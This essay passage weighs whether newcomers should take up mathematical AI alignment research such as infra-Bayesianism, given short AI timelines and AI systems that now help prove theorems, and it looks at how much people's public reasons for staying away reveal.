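David Manheim defended mathematical safety research more broadly in 2023. He founded ALTER and Kosoy commented on his draft, so he is not a neutral judge, but his argument could hold even if timelines are short. He pointed out that many experimental safety projects study problems that foundational researchers had identified years earlier, so an unfinished theory can still be useful. He also argued that policy and ordinary alignment methods might keep roughly human-level AI under control for a decade or two and then fail with much more capable systems. On that view, people would still need the theory after powerful AI arrived.

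To put numbers on his point about uncertainty, suppose a mathematician needs two years of preparation and thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI arrives in three years and a 20% chance that it takes twenty.

- In the fast case, the mathematician gets one useful year of research.
- In the slow case, there are eighteen.
- The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 18 = 4.4 years, of which 3.6 come from the slow case.

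Someone who thinks the slow case is unlikely can therefore still have good reason to prepare for it. But the calculation weights every year equally, and a year of work may matter more when only three remain. Someone who could start useful experiments immediately would also get three years of work in the fast case and twenty in the slow one, so the mathematician would have to be considerably better at theory than at experiments to make up the difference.

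Manheim thought this was often true, because the people likely to contribute to mathematical safety were not equally suited to deep learning research, and by 2023 language-model safety no longer seemed to badly need the money that theory would take. Kosoy gave Petillo a similar reason for her own choice, saying that her skills and advantages were in mathematics, not policy. This is probably the best reply for a trained theorist, but it gives little reason to choose theory to a student who could still learn either kind of work.

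### When a machine can do the proofs

AI's progress in mathematics gave newcomers another reason to hesitate in 2026. An AI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, an eighty-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and AI systems later proved other major theorems. Someone who starts a doctorate now will probably finish in the early 2030s and may reasonably expect machines to be doing most of the proving by then.

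This has already happened to some extent in infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak developed their October 2026 paper in many brainstorming sessions with GPT-5.6 and later GPT-6. GPT-6 Astra improved their regret bound to √T, which gave the paper its main theorem, and a doctoral student would have been proud of the idea behind the improvement. Up to constants and logarithms, it reduces the bound over a million rounds from 10,000 to 1,000.

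Kosoy and Pathak had already framed the problem GPT-6 Astra worked on, and a known lower bound provided a growth rate to aim for. The paper is good evidence that AI can strengthen a theorem in this field, but it doesn't show that AI could have chosen the setting. The year's other new paper, by Aryal and colleagues, reports an implementation and experiments, so it reveals little about how AI changes theorem proving.

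### Who chooses the problems?

One reviewer of Kosoy's 2023 article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, had recommended it to colleagues in mathematics and thought automation made the agenda more important. People liked to talk about automating alignment research, the reviewer wrote, but "who is thinking hard about what those armies of researchers are supposed to do?" The reviewer suggested that one of their main tasks could be to solve the problems Kosoy had set out. Another commenter, who also expected research to be automated, thought the agenda was aesthetically nice but preferred approaches that rely on that automation.

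People might remain necessary for choosing good definitions, which Resolution's founders suggest may be the hardest part of mathematics. Researchers acquire the judgement this takes through long experience and intensive mentorship, and when Resolution launched in 2026, its founders thought models still had less of it than the best humans.

In an earlier forum exchange, one participant claimed that a specialised AI could speed up infra-Bayesianism only as much as "random mathematicians" could, by proving theorems without understanding what the research was for, and that an AI able to do the rest of the research would be dangerous. The other replied that checking an answer often takes less time than producing it, and that even modest help would matter because so few people had worked on the problem. GPT-6 Astra's contribution fits the first participant's description of what AI can do, but it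 also supports the reply, since a better theorem was a substantial gain for a group of three.

The need for human judgement is a better reason for an experienced mathematician to join than for a beginner. Beginners usually develop judgement by proving smaller results under supervision, and models can increasingly prove those results for them. Resolution doesn't plan to recruit people who need substantial mentorship, and acknowledges that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers. It also hopes to collect data on how experts choose problems so that models can learn to choose them better. A student who spends five years learning to pose good problems can't be sure that people will still be better at it than models by the end.

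On the other hand, faster proofs weaken the complaint that theory takes too long. If a few months of notes can lead to a nearly optimal theorem, a programme that once needed decades might need only years. Resolution is betting on something like this, though its founders aren't confident that automation will work in time. Someone who expects machines to do theory quickly soon can't dismiss the agenda for being too slow, though they may still doubt that it will need them personally.

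### How much public statements reveal

The public explanations for not working on infra-Bayesianism come from a few forum commenters, a blogger who wrote that timelines were short, and Kosoy's account of MIRI. Almost all these people had at least looked at the theory or the wider agenda. This evidence leaves out learning theorists who have never heard of the theory, and they can't have rejected it because of timelines.

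People may not give their real reason for staying away. Someone who found the mathematics too difficult might prefer to say that there isn't enough time, and someone who doubted the whole programme might politely complain about the notation. Practical circumstances can also decide whether someone joins. One reader of Abram Demski's advertisement thought it could be the perfect job, but only if their postdoc, which ended in August, couldn't be extended.

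People's behavior is slightly better evidence. Resolution tells readers that superintelligence may be only a few years away, yet its learning theory team reportedly received more applications than it could handle. Short timelines evidently don't drive everyone away from theory. But Resolution also plans to combine theory with experiments and automation, so its applicants may expect it to produce useful results much sooner than Kosoy's plan would. Some of the doubt may therefore be about how long her agenda would take, rather than about mathematics itself.

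The participants in Aryal and colleagues' project joined when AI was already advancing rapidly, but because the project was short and part-time, they could find out what the theory was useful for without first committing their careers to it.
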